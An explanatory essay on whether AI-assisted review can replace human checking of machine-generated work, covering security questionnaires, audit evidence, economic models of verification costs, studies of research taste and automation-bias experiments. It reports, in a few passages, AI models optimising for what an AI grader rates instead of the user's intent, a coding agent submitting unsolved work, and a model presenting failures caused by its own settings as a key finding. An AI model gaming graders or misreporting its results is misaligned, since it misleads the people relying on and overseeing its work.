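# Can AI-assisted review by customers and auditors replace human checking of machine-generated work?

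## What it means to check machine-generated work

AI-assisted review means having an AI model read a piece of work and report problems in it, whether or not a person decides afterwards. An artifact is any piece of work that others rely on, such as computer code, a consultant's report, a mathematical proof, a safety analysis or a form about a company's security. The producer is whoever makes the artifact, and the reviewer is whoever decides whether to rely on it, such as a colleague, a customer or an auditor.

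When people did both the writing and the reviewing, reading a document generally took less time than writing it. A producer can now use a language model to generate a hundred pages in minutes, faster than a person can read them, so reviewers have an obvious reason to use a model too. Some people conclude that humans can give up verification and only choose what is worth making. Verification means establishing that an artifact is correct by comparing it with a rule, the facts, or a specification, which is a statement of what the artifact is supposed to do or show. Whether a machine can take over verification depends largely on which of these comparisons it can make.

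### A questionnaire and its readers

Before a company buys online software, it usually sends the seller a security questionnaire. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry nonprofit, publishes a standard one, *STAR Level 1* (2026), made up of yes/no questions that a customer or auditor may want to ask a cloud provider. An earlier version had 261 questions, down from 310, according to the Alliance's *Industry Leadership*. Answering them is tedious, and suppliers have begun to automate the work. Conveyor, which sells AI for this, describes a client whose sales staff had been working from their own saved copies of old answers.

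Suppose a firm of twelve people sells payroll software, and a prospective customer sends it a security questionnaire. The firm's AI drafts every answer in a few minutes from the written security policy and earlier questionnaires. One question is whether the firm requires administrators to use multi-factor authentication, a login that needs something besides a password, such as a code from a phone. The AI finds this rule in the policy and drafts a yes. But last spring an engineer switched off multi-factor authentication on one old server to get a backup script working, and forgot to switch it back on. The operations manager skims the draft, signs it and sends it.

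The customer uses another AI to read the answers. It reports that one is blank and that two others give different periods for keeping backups. The supplier corrects both faults, and a purchasing manager approves the deal. Some months later, the customer's auditor needs to know whether the customer vets its suppliers, and relies on the questionnaire and the AI's report on file. Everyone involved has been honest, but no one has checked the answers against the server.

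### Consistent, true, fit for purpose

A reviewer could check whether this questionnaire is consistent and complete, whether its answers are true, or whether it serves its purpose. The customer's AI checked consistency and completeness well. Blank answers and contradictions appear in the text itself, so a model can look for them across hundreds of answers, a task that people find tedious.

In June 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) launched a similar working service, Valid-AI-ted, in which a language model grades each of a supplier's answers against the Alliance's guidance. The supplier gets a private report and, with a passing score, a public badge. Members of the Alliance may revise and resubmit without limit, and others up to ten times. When the Alliance extended the service to questionnaires about AI systems that November, the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) described the badge as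 a sign that the self-assessment met its benchmarks for "completeness, clarity, and governance maturity". A grader that reads only text can certify about that much. In June the Alliance had gone further, promising assurance that the self-assessment had "achieved a robust security baseline". That is harder to believe, because a supplier that fails can improve either its security or its wording, and the grader receives the same sort of text in both cases.

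To learn whether the payroll firm's answer is true, someone has to try logging in to the server with a password alone, or obtain the server's settings. A 2022 dispute concerned almost the same question. International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, applied to the insurer Travelers for cyberattack insurance. The application form, quoted in Taft's *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims*, had a question on whether the applicant "requires multi-factor authentication for administrative or privileged access". The company answered yes. After a ransomware attack that May, Travelers investigated and said it found the extra login step only on the firewall and not on the servers, according to Browne Jacobson. Travelers sued in July to cancel the policy. No judge ruled on who was right, because by late August the two sides had agreed to treat the policy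 as void from the start, Insurance Journal (2022) reported.

The quoted question is unclear about which systems it covers. A careful human or machine reader could have noticed this and asked, but the answer would have been another statement from the same company.

Numbers can mislead in the same way. In January 2021 the defense contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 for its security controls to the US military, on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that the correct score was −142, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. Both scores are possible on that scale, so a reader couldn't tell from the 104 alone that it was wrong.

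A model that has only the document can still catch some false statements. It can flag answers that contradict each other, or a claim to run software that its maker withdrew years ago, if the model's training data included the withdrawal. It cannot catch a false statement that is plausible and consistent with the rest of the document, and an AI that drafts answers from company policy is likely to produce false statements of that kind.

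The design of experiments on AI readers can exclude this problem. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) describes a test in which several models assessed pairs of security questions and answers. The researchers wrote the answers themselves, modelling them on real assessments, so most were positive and some admitted weaknesses. This is a sensible way to test whether a model can weigh the risks that a supplier admits to. But the answers did not describe a real supplier, so they could not be true or false.

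Auditors faced this difficulty long before language models. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Under its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, an auditor cannot conclude that a control works just by asking the company's staff. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than second-hand evidence, and gathering more poor evidence does not make up for its quality. The stronger procedures include reperformance, in which the auditor carries out the control independently. The standard governs only financial audits, but the same reasoning applies to a purchasing manager, who gets no independent evidence by asking the payroll firm more questions.

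The questionnaire is meant to tell the customer whether it can safely hand over its employees' salaries and bank details. It can fail to do so even if every answer is true, because the supplier might also send that data to a printing company that no question covers. The document would then meet a specification that was itself wrong. IDC (2026), a market research firm, makes a similar complaint based on its conversations with corporate security teams, saying that vendor reviews collect reassurance and rarely evidence. Sridhar (2026), in *Nobody Trusts the Security Questionnaire. We Rely on It Anyway*, calls the process a self-assessment that the sender distrusts and the receiver accepts. An AI could well suggest missing questions if somebody told it what the customer meant to do with the software.

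The same three questions apply to code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a reviewer who has passing tests and a short list of changed lines but still may not know whether the tests exercised the behavior that matters. Jarmak also reports 1,750 runs of coding agents on 50 tasks. One of the four models submitted work in all of its trials, and an outside check found that it had solved the task in 44% of them.

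### Counting what a reviewer finds

Recall is the share of errors that a reviewer finds. A false alarm is a report of an error that doesn't exist. If 10 of 261 answers are false and an AI flags 12 answers, including 4 of the false ones, its recall is 40% and it has raised 8 false alarms.

A recall figure means little unless the reader knows which errors it is measured against. In the payroll example, the customer's AI found both faults that were visible in the text but missed the one false statement, so its recall was 100% for the first kind of error and zero for the second.

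False alarms also take time, because someone has to investigate each one. According to *AI Coding Assistants*, the Linux kernel's rules for AI contributions, many of the unverified bug reports that maintainers receive are invalid. When an AI tool flags a possible bug that isn't trivial, it must therefore try to build a reproducer, a procedure that triggers the bug. A maintainer who has a reproducer can run it to check whether the bug occurs, instead of judging how convincing the report sounds.

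### What "replace" can mean

People who say that AI can replace human checking may have different arrangements in mind. In the mildest, the AI reads the work first and a person decides, as when the purchasing manager receives the AI's report and approves or refuses. How much human checking remains depends partly on whether the manager examines the work as well as the report. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output or lack of warnings with too little checking, makes that less likely. The amount of human checking also depends on whether a refusal has any effect. Jarmak distinguishes advisory review, where the work can go ahead despite a recorded rejection, from a gate, where a rejection stops it.

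Alternatively, the AI decides and people check a sample. For example, a customer with a thousand suppliers might let the AI accept or refuse them and have its staff examine fifty of the acceptances. The way they pick the fifty determines what they can conclude. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors may select items because they look suspicious, but they may not project the results onto the rest. A random sample does allow an estimate, though a less precise one than people tend to expect. If all fifty hold up, the share of bad acceptances could still be nearly 6% at the usual 95% confidence level, or close to sixty suppliers in a thousand. Even that estimate assumes the staff checked the fifty against the suppliers' actual systems, because rereading the documents would show only whether they agree with the AI about the wording.

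In the remaining arrangement, no person checks the work. The AI accepts the questionnaire and the order goes out. People then learn of errors from the consequences, as Travelers learned about its client's servers from a ransomware attack. Evidence that an AI helps a person who makes the final decision is not evidence for this arrangement, though advocates sometimes treat it as if it were.

Volume pushes an organization toward checking less. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, model the pressure in scientific publishing with a ratio,

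Λ = R · C / B,

where R is the number of claims that arrive in a period, C the cost of settling one, and B the capacity for settling them. When Λ is above 1, reviewers can verify only a fraction 1/Λ of the claims and must judge the rest by appearances. Applied to questionnaires, forty a month at ten hours each, with a hundred staff hours available, give Λ = 4, so the staff can properly verify one in four.

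In the model, the cost C is the raw cost of a check divided by its decisiveness, which ranges from 0 to 1. A six-minute reading with a decisiveness of 0.01 therefore has the same C as a ten-hour inspection that settles the matter. An AI that reads all forty documents relieves the pressure only to the extent that its reading is decisive, whereas an AI that tests logins could relieve it a lot. The model also implies that if checks are rare enough and polishing takes little enough effort, an author does best to put all effort into appearances. This result is theoretical, but You and colleagues cite a 2024 trial at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in which authors could game an AI checklist assistant with fabricated justifications.

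### Finding errors and answering for them

The operations manager's signature on the payroll questionnaire made the firm answerable for what the document states, but signing it did not catch any errors. The president of International Control Services had signed both the insurance application and a statement about multi-factor authentication, and the company was left with no cover for any claim, past or future. MORSECORP paid $4.6 million to settle allegations, having corrected its score only in June 2023, eleven months after the consultant's warning and three months after a subpoena. A signature gives the signer a reason to check and gives the other side someone to pursue, but it does not show that the signer checked anything.

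Insurers call a signed statement like the president's an attestation. Auditors use the word more narrowly, for an independent auditor's signed opinion that a stated claim holds, such as a SOC 2 report on a company's security controls. The claim itself is an assertion, which *Definitions of Terms*, a glossary of the US attestation standards, defines as a declaration about whether something meets given criteria. The company remains responsible for the thing described, and the auditor only reports on it, as the Journal of Accountancy explains. So the payroll firm would be responsible for its server, and an auditor who attested to its controls would be responsible for the opinion.

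Several rulebooks keep this responsibility with people or companies, no matter how much of the work machines do. Linux contributors add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit their code. The kernel's rules forbid AI agents from adding this line, and the person who adds it must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 27 - 34)*, a manufacturer assumes responsibility for a product's compliance by drawing up the declaration of conformity. The Cloud Security Alliance questionnaire allows a third party to carry out a control while the provider stays accountable to the customer.

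An AI reviewer could therefore find more errors than any human without settling who is liable when it misses one. Requiring a human signature also does not restore human checking. Jarmak advises assigning responsibility only to those who have control. A manager who signs hundreds of answers in an hour, with no access to the servers, has liability but very little control.

### Four questions for every case

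Cases of AI-assisted review differ in so many details that it helps to put the same questions to each.

The customer's AI saw only a document. In *Valid-AI-ted*, Reavis (2025), writing as head of the Cloud Security Alliance, hopes that the Alliance's scoring service will one day draw on system settings and audit logs, which would let it see much more. For now, the Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* describes automated scoring of submitted questionnaires, with third-party audit as a separate and higher level.

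Nobody can tell what an AI-assisted review missed until someone finds the errors another way. Repeated reviews of the same work may also differ. Compliance Week's *ECI-CW TPRM 2026* (2026) reports a warning from conference panelists that AI's randomness and bias can undermine the vetting of suppliers.

The value of a check depends partly on how independent it is of the producer. If the supplier and the customer use the same model, their errors may be correlated, meaning that they go wrong together more often than chance would predict. The Cloud Security Alliance also licenses its scoring rubric and prompts to makers of compliance software, who could use them to tune a tool that drafts answers to the grader that marks them.

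And what was left to people? At the payroll firm, somebody had to know about the backup script. The engineer did, and nobody asked.

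## The argument that AI will do the checking and people will keep taste

An optimist could answer that the payroll firm and its customer used too little AI. If the customer's AI reviewer had permission to try the logins, it would find the unprotected server within seconds. The payroll firm would expect this, so it would have its own AI try every login before the questionnaire went out, and the operations manager would learn about the backup script in time.

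The same reasoning extends to code, consultants' reports and safety analyses. In its strongest form it has five steps:

1. AI produces artifacts faster than people can read them, so people cannot go on checking everything themselves.
2. Customers and auditors get AI reviewers too, which read every page and report errors cheaply.
3. Producers expect this and run the same checks before they send anything.
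4. A producer whose work still contains errors loses business to one whose work does not, so competition removes errors of correctness.
5. Once all the work on offer is correct, it differs only in whether it is worth having. What remains for people is taste and curation.

Taste means judging which correct or acceptable work is worth having, and curation means selecting which of many works to keep. An editor choosing among forty accurate textbooks needs both, but has no reason to work through the exercises again.

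For this argument to hold, AI reviewers only need to be cheap and more reliable than the tired people they replace, and on some kinds of work AI models already are. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train and test AI models, hired 12 junior accountants to do simplified versions of tasks from its own accounting benchmark. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports that the accountants averaged about 37%, while Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts. The model finished each attempt in under ten minutes, and most of the accountants' attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Mercor has a commercial interest in such comparisons and chose well-defined tasks that a grader could mark, though accountants do plenty of work of that sort.

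Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about using AI, tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he reports that the model still falls well behind people in places, but that the unevenness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". This is one experienced user's impression, but it is close to the premise the argument depends on.

### What auditors and programmers say

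*Rethinking Compliance*, a post on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, makes this argument about auditors. It draws on WebTrust audits, which examine the companies that issue the certificates web browsers use to recognise sites. Each audit takes the audit firm between 350 and well over 1,500 hours. Matching the client's policies against standard templates takes 5–10% of that time, and going through routine processes such as system change logs takes another 15–20%. In a thousand-hour audit, that amounts to 200 to 300 hours of work that the post describes as largely automatable.

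At present, AI tools mostly help the company being audited. It can generate large volumes of perfectly formatted evidence while its auditors still read by hand, which Unmitigated Risk calls "automation asymmetry". The proposed remedy is to give auditors AI that can assess the evidence critically. Companies would run similar systems on themselves all year, so that an audit brings no last-minute surprises. Human auditors would still make the judgement calls, such as whether a shortfall counts as a finding or only a recommendation.

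This covers most of the five steps but reaches a milder conclusion. Future auditors would also investigate anomalies and assess whether controls work, rather than only confirming that they are documented. They would still be verifying, but with less to read first.

The claim about taste has become common among programmers and artists. The programmer Christine Lemmer-Webber complains that there are "a billion" blog posts about it and singles out *Taste Is All That's Left*, which rose to the top of two forums popular with programmers. In *But where does taste come from?*, Lemmer-Webber (2026) writes that people fear AI can do useful things better than they can and hope that taste still gives them an edge. She thinks most of them are mistaken, for reasons given below.

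### When both sides run the same check

Suppose a report contains 20 errors and an AI reviewer finds 80% of them. The producer runs the reviewer, corrects 16 errors and sends the report. The customer then runs the same reviewer. If it misses the same errors each time, it finds none of the 4 that remain. A second reviewer that also finds 80% of errors, but whose misses are independent of the first's, would find about 3 of them.

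The customer is much better off with 4 errors than with 20. But the clean result shows only that the producer ran the tool, which the customer could have guessed. Competition can push producers to remove the errors that the available reviewers detect, but producers have no commercial reason to remove the rest until somebody else finds them.

A producer may also try to pass the check rather than to be right. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which he warns may differ from what the user intended (Mowshowitz, 2026). If a producer uses such a model and a customer grades the work with another, the grades could rise while the work gets worse by the customer's own standards.

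### A rival forecast: human checking becomes scarce

Three economists forecast in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, February 2026) that human verification will limit what an economy full of AI agents can achieve, which is close to the opposite of the taste argument. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

Their economic model starts from two costs. The cost to automate, c_A, is the cost of having an AI agent do a task, and it falls exponentially as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost to verify, c_H, is the cost of having a person check that the agent did the task properly. It can fall only so far, because human time is limited and some consequences take years to appear, such as whether a bridge coating lasts thirty years.

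The measurability gap, Δm, is the difference between what agents can do and what people can afford to verify. It determines the verifiable share, s_v, which is the part of the agents' work that people can confirm is useful and not merely plausible. Suppose a company needs 100 kinds of document. This year an AI can cheaply draft 30 of them, and the company can afford to have its staff check all 30. In three years the AI can draft 90, but the company can afford to have only 50 checked. The gap has grown from 0 to 40, and the verifiable share has fallen from 100% to 56%.

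Catalini and colleagues sort all work by these two costs, which gives four regimes:

| | Affordable to verify | Unaffordable to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

A short script that a programmer can run immediately would belong in the Safe Industrial Zone. Fitting a staircase is Human Artisan work because it is hard to automate but easy to test by climbing the stairs. Deciding which junior colleague to trust with a difficult client is probably Pure Tacit. The payroll firm's questionnaire would fall in the Runaway Risk Zone because an AI drafts it in minutes, but a customer with hundreds of suppliers can't spend ten hours on each.

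The economists use the same distinction to explain which AI products caught on early. Users can judge chat replies, images and short pieces of code in seconds. They can't judge results that quickly when agents take on longer jobs with more at stake, but companies remain under pressure to use them. Once execution costs almost nothing, more of it adds little, and whatever is still expensive limits the value anyone gets. In this forecast, the expensive input is a person who can tell whether the work is right and will accept liability for it.

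Firms therefore arrange themselves like a sandwich, with people setting the intent, machines doing the work, and people verifying and underwriting the result. The taste argument keeps the first two layers but removes human verification and underwriting. Catalini and colleagues evidently used all three layers themselves, since they thank four AI systems for "scalable execution" and credit themselves with "intent and verification".

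### Why competition might add errors

The two forecasts conflict most directly over whether competition removes errors. Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to find it profitable to use unverified AI work, because the firm keeps the savings while other people bear much of the risk. They call this cost to people outside the deal a "Trojan Horse" externality.

Suppose a firm sells landlords safety reports on rented flats for $500 each. An AI drafts each report for $1, and one report in ten contains an error that eventually costs a tenant $10,000. An inspector could catch these errors for $300 a report, but that would cut the firm's profit from $499 a report to $199. Each inspection would save tenants $1,000 on average, which is well worth the $300, but the firm doesn't receive that money. A rival that paid for inspections would have to charge more or earn less. If landlords can't tell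 careful reports from careless ones, they will buy whichever is cheaper.

AI reviewers would help if they could detect the errors from the text alone. If finding them takes a visit to the flat, competition favours the firm that skips the visit. Making the firm pay for tenants' losses would give it a reason to visit, which is why Catalini and colleagues want liability rules and insurance for AI work. Competition works much better where customers soon suffer from an error and know whom to blame, as when a restaurant overcharges its regulars by mistake and they complain the same evening.

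### What the economists assume and what they derive

Most of the economists' forecast follows from assuming that human time is finite, that the cost to automate keeps falling, and that biology and slow feedback keep the cost to verify from falling nearly as fast. These assumptions lead almost directly to a widening gap between the two costs and to the conclusion that verification limits the value of AI work. The economists also predict that pay for work whose quality a metric can capture will fall toward the cost of computing, however prestigious the work used to be, while income will go to people whose work no metric can capture or who accept liability for machine output.

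The argument therefore depends mostly on the assumption about c_H. That assumption is plausible for a thirty-year bridge coating but much less plausible for a program with a good set of tests, where a machine can do the comparison and a person only has to trust the tests. Catalini and colleagues don't treat c_H as fixed either, and they recommend better monitoring and training so that verification can grow along with AI.

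The economists reject the obvious answer to the taste argument, that AI reviewers will bring down the cost to verify as fast as the cost to automate falls. Using AI to verify AI "manufactures false confidence", they write, because the two systems have correlated blind spots. This claim depends on how often AI models make the same mistakes, which nobody can derive from cost curves. If the claim is wrong, or if reviewers can be made different enough from producers, much of the forecast that human verification will be scarce also fails.

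The economists don't support the claim that people will keep taste, either. They expect AI to take over much of what now passes for judgement and creativity as metrics cover more kinds of work, and they suggest that human intuition may largely be the processing of data that nobody has yet learned to compress.

### Can AI models judge which research is worth doing?

Both forecasts leave people at least some say over what is worth making, so it matters how well AI models can judge this. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested them on AI safety research, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm. A model had to pick which of two research proposals an experienced researcher had preferred.

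Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. It first inferred questions that might have prompted 93 proposals people had written for a research fellowship. After some editing, the team had 45 questions, and Opus generated 135 new proposals in response. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the new proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They scored alone first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

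Baig and colleagues kept only the pairs in which one researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs in total. To estimate how well people do, they compared each preference with scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person who expressed it. The scores matched the preferences 77% of the time. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, which is a more usual comparison.

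Claude Fable 5 did best, matching the preferences 60% of the time. The other models scored as low as about 41%, and none of them did clearly better than guessing. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so even Fable's lead over chance is narrow. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance here, though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with people.

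Some of the failures look fixable. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they and the researchers had both been told not to dwell on that. Fable scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If the team scored all the pairs the same way, Fable must have got only about a quarter of the other 18 right, far worse than guessing. Hiding the question raised models' accuracy on those 18 by 17 points. Fable's accuracy also rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the maximum.

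A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable had a fair chance to think. The researchers spent roughly ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and Fable did little written reasoning and had no web search. The objection is reasonable, because an hour with each proposal might have raised both scores, though it is hard to say which would have risen more.

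### How much of taste is checking?

Before discussion, and counting judgements at every level of confidence, the researchers agreed with one another on 53% of pairs from the same question, barely better than chance. Agreement reached 68% only for strongly confident judgements after discussion, and requiring a minimum gap in scores raised it further. The 77% for people therefore covers only the choices they found clearest. On ordinary pairs, experts may not share a taste that a model could match.

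Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the disagreements by cause, with an AI model's help. In 17% of cases, one of the researchers had misread the proposal, and in another 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. The largest named category, at 23%, was different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. Disagreements over how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty, which come closest to pure taste, made up 21%.

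If this is typical, the taste argument has a problem even where people judge better than machines. It depends on taste being separate from checking, but these experts often disagreed because one of them had not read carefully or did not know something. A curator who stopped checking would make more of these mistakes and think they were preferences.

### Tests on real work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders held the models to the same standard as an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. All of the work would have needed revision or been rejected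 if a person had handed it in.

Part of the problem was poor taste. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a cluttered chart, where a designer made a simple one. GPT-6 Astra made a different kind of mistake while running a small experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A person choosing among findings by taste alone might well have kept this one because it was surprising. Someone had to check the settings to see that it was false.

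*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and again none of the six met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. A model that acts as curator may also tend to rate its own output, or output like it, above equally good or better work. This self-preference is a serious fault if the model made some of the candidates.

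Evidence from other fields is more limited but consistent. The evaluation group METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In graphic design, Full Bleed's *A designer-annotated benchmark for judging AI graphic design* describes a separate dataset, also called TASTE, for which two groups of five professionals judged the output of four image generators on qualities such as typography and layout. It reports that commonly used AI judges did not agree with the professionals.

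All this supports the claim that AI models are now weak at judging what is worth having, but they may not stay weak. Epoch has dropped one basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Applying a preference also becomes verification once somebody has written it down as a rule, and engineers at OpenAI have turned some of their preferences about code into rules for machines to enforce.

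The results do not support the claim that people need *only* make such judgements. A model could pick the wrong research proposal and also miss an error in the right one. To show that people can stop verifying, someone would have to measure how many errors get through when they do.

### Where taste comes from

Lemmer-Webber objects that people acquire taste by doing the work. They try something they expect to like and find they don't, they have a lucky accident, or they work around a weakness and the workaround becomes their style. Someone who only picks from a machine's output gets little of this. People who want to make a living from their taste would therefore have to spend a lot of time working without AI.

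The usual counterexamples are the record producer Rick Rubin and Steve Jobs of Apple, both famous for their taste in things other people made. Lemmer-Webber answers that both men had power over exceptional practitioners, who had strong taste of their own and did work far from the average. A language model's output tends toward the average of what it learned from, so the person directing it has to supply all the taste.

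She adds that AI may weaken the taste people already have. Readers of *Taste Is All That's Left* said it sounded machine-written. Its author reread it, agreed that his writing had declined, and partly blamed a year of reading AI output every day. One writer's account is weak evidence, but experimenters have begun to test whether people lose skills that they hand over to AI.

Catalini and colleagues make a similar argument about expertise in general, including the expertise needed to verify. In their model, people build expertise through routine work, so firms that automate entry-level jobs save money now but have fewer experts later. They call this the Missing Junior Loop. Senior staff make the shortage worse by turning what they know into training data for the systems that replace them. A firm that followed the taste argument and gave all its checking to AI would no longer develop people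 with judgement.

The claim that people learn only by practice is probably too strong. A film critic who has never directed can learn a great deal from watching thousands of films and arguing about them, and curators might learn from curating in the same way if the candidates differ enough. Catalini and colleagues also propose a more deliberate remedy, "synthetic practice", in which people would train on AI-generated exercises. This could help them master a skill sooner and show them earlier what they are good at.

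This should work well for verification. A trainee auditor could work through a hundred invented client files with planted errors and see what she had missed after each one, which is more feedback than a junior gets in a year of real audits. Taste is harder to teach this way because somebody has to decide which choice was better. If an AI model decides, trainees learn the preferences of a judge that was barely better than guessing on research proposals. If experts decide, they have to agree first, and the ten researchers mostly didn't. The remaining option is to carry out the proposal and see the result, which takes one or two people four months for the fellowship projects behind TASTE.

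## Experiments on people who check AI output

Planting errors in a document is also the simplest way to measure how well people check, because the researcher knows where every error is and can count how many a reviewer finds. In several recent experiments, people checked work that contained planted errors and that they believed an AI had produced. The results show how well people check, which is the standard an AI reviewer would have to beat.

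### Two kinds of error

People who rely on a machine's help can make commission errors, in which they follow its wrong advice, and omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Both terms come from Mosier and colleagues' definition of automation bias, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software.

At the payroll firm, the operations manager made a commission error by signing the AI's false answer. The customer's purchasing manager made an omission error by assuming that the AI's report listed every problem.

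The usual explanation is a lack of attention. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that people become complacent when their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. According to *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, Parasuraman and Manzey also consider lack of attention central to automation bias. A purchasing manager with three contracts to negotiate has good reason to spend less time on an AI report that is nearly always right, and usually loses nothing by doing so.

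People may check a reliable system less well than an unreliable one. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes research in which complacency was more likely with highly reliable systems and affected experts as well as novices. In one experiment, people caught more failures when the machine was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the whole task by hand.

Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 answers with 100 errors, and a reviewer catches 70 of them. A better AI makes only 20 errors, but the reviewer has become less careful and catches 6. The customer now receives 14 errors instead of 30, even though the share of errors the reviewer catches has fallen from 70% to 30%. The reviewer may not have noticed any change.

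Language models may make this worse because they write well. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* suggests that people are more likely to accept a recommendation without thinking of an alternative if it is fluent and coherent. AI reviewers can also defer too readily to the tools they use.

### Checking figures in company reports

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, paid 2,784 people on the crowdworking site Prolific to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each person saw ten emissions tables. A statement above each table gave a company's emissions for a certain year and category, "according to the AI", and the person had to mark it correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the statements themselves, copying the kinds of mistakes that language models had made on similar tables.

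The researchers varied three things at random. Half the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one. Half saw three wrong figures at the start, while the others saw three right ones. Half could win a bonus of £0.75 if they finished among the most accurate 10%. Everyone then saw the same seven tables, four with a wrong figure and three with a right one, and only these seven counted towards their score.

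Recall depended mostly on the kind of error. Participants caught 82% of garbled numbers, such as one with two digits mixed up, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. A careful person can find both kinds of error by comparing the statement with the table. Participants caught only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for a valid figure, even though every screen displayed those rules. They did no better when the figure was right but hard to understand. Only 21% accepted a correct figure for BlackBerry that depended on the difference between two ways of counting emissions from electricity.

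Overall, participants judged about two thirds of the seven figures correctly. Someone who rejected all seven without reading them would have scored 57%.

Neither the bonus nor the first three figures made a clear difference, but having to type in a correction did. Participants who had to do so rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. They were slightly more accurate, at 68% against 66%, but that difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and how long they took. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to reject figures, whether or not the figures were wrong.

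About 1,230 of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. The sceptics among them caught more errors and were more accurate overall, which Beck and colleagues treat as a reason to consider who does the reviewing. But more than half of the scored figures in this test were wrong, which favoured suspicious reviewers. The sceptics also rejected more correct figures. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, the harm from these false alarms might well have outweighed the benefit of catching more errors.

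The experiment had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so it shows how well ordinary people check this kind of output, but not how much of the failure was due to automation bias. The BlackBerry result suggests that much of the failure came from the difficulty of the task, since people who defer to a machine would have accepted that figure.

### When a second AI explains the answer

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested how help affects people who review AI output. They asked 162 people to judge answers, such as where a study took place or what it found, that an AI had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. Each person judged 15 answers, and on average 30% were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs a keyword search ranked most relevant, and the third had an explanation written by a language model.

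| | Full article | Retrieved paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |

The first two rows show that the AI explanation nearly halved the time and that the differences in accuracy were small enough to be chance. The last row can be calculated from the two above it. If x is the share of wrong answers caught and y the share of right answers accepted, then accuracy is 0.7y + 0.3x and acceptance is 0.7y + 0.3(1 − x). Subtracting acceptance from accuracy and solving for x gives x = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 0.40 for the explanation group.

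The people who were shown explanations accepted almost every answer. They missed three in five of the wrong answers, but their overall accuracy stayed high because most of the answers were right. A company that measured its reviewers by speed and overall accuracy would probably choose to give them explanations.

The second AI's explanations raised participants' trust in the AI that had produced the answers from 4.1 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale. Participants did not say they trusted the explanations themselves more than others trusted the article or the paragraphs.

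The experiment tested AI explanations under unfavorable conditions, though. The researchers told the explaining model to justify each answer, right or wrong, but told participants that a different AI would check it. The model sometimes objected anyway, but it mostly defended the answers. It was also a small model on its lowest reasoning setting. A strong model told to look for errors might have helped people catch more of them, so the 40% figure can't be generalized to all AI-assisted review. It does apply when a supplier sends customers AI-written justifications along with its answers.

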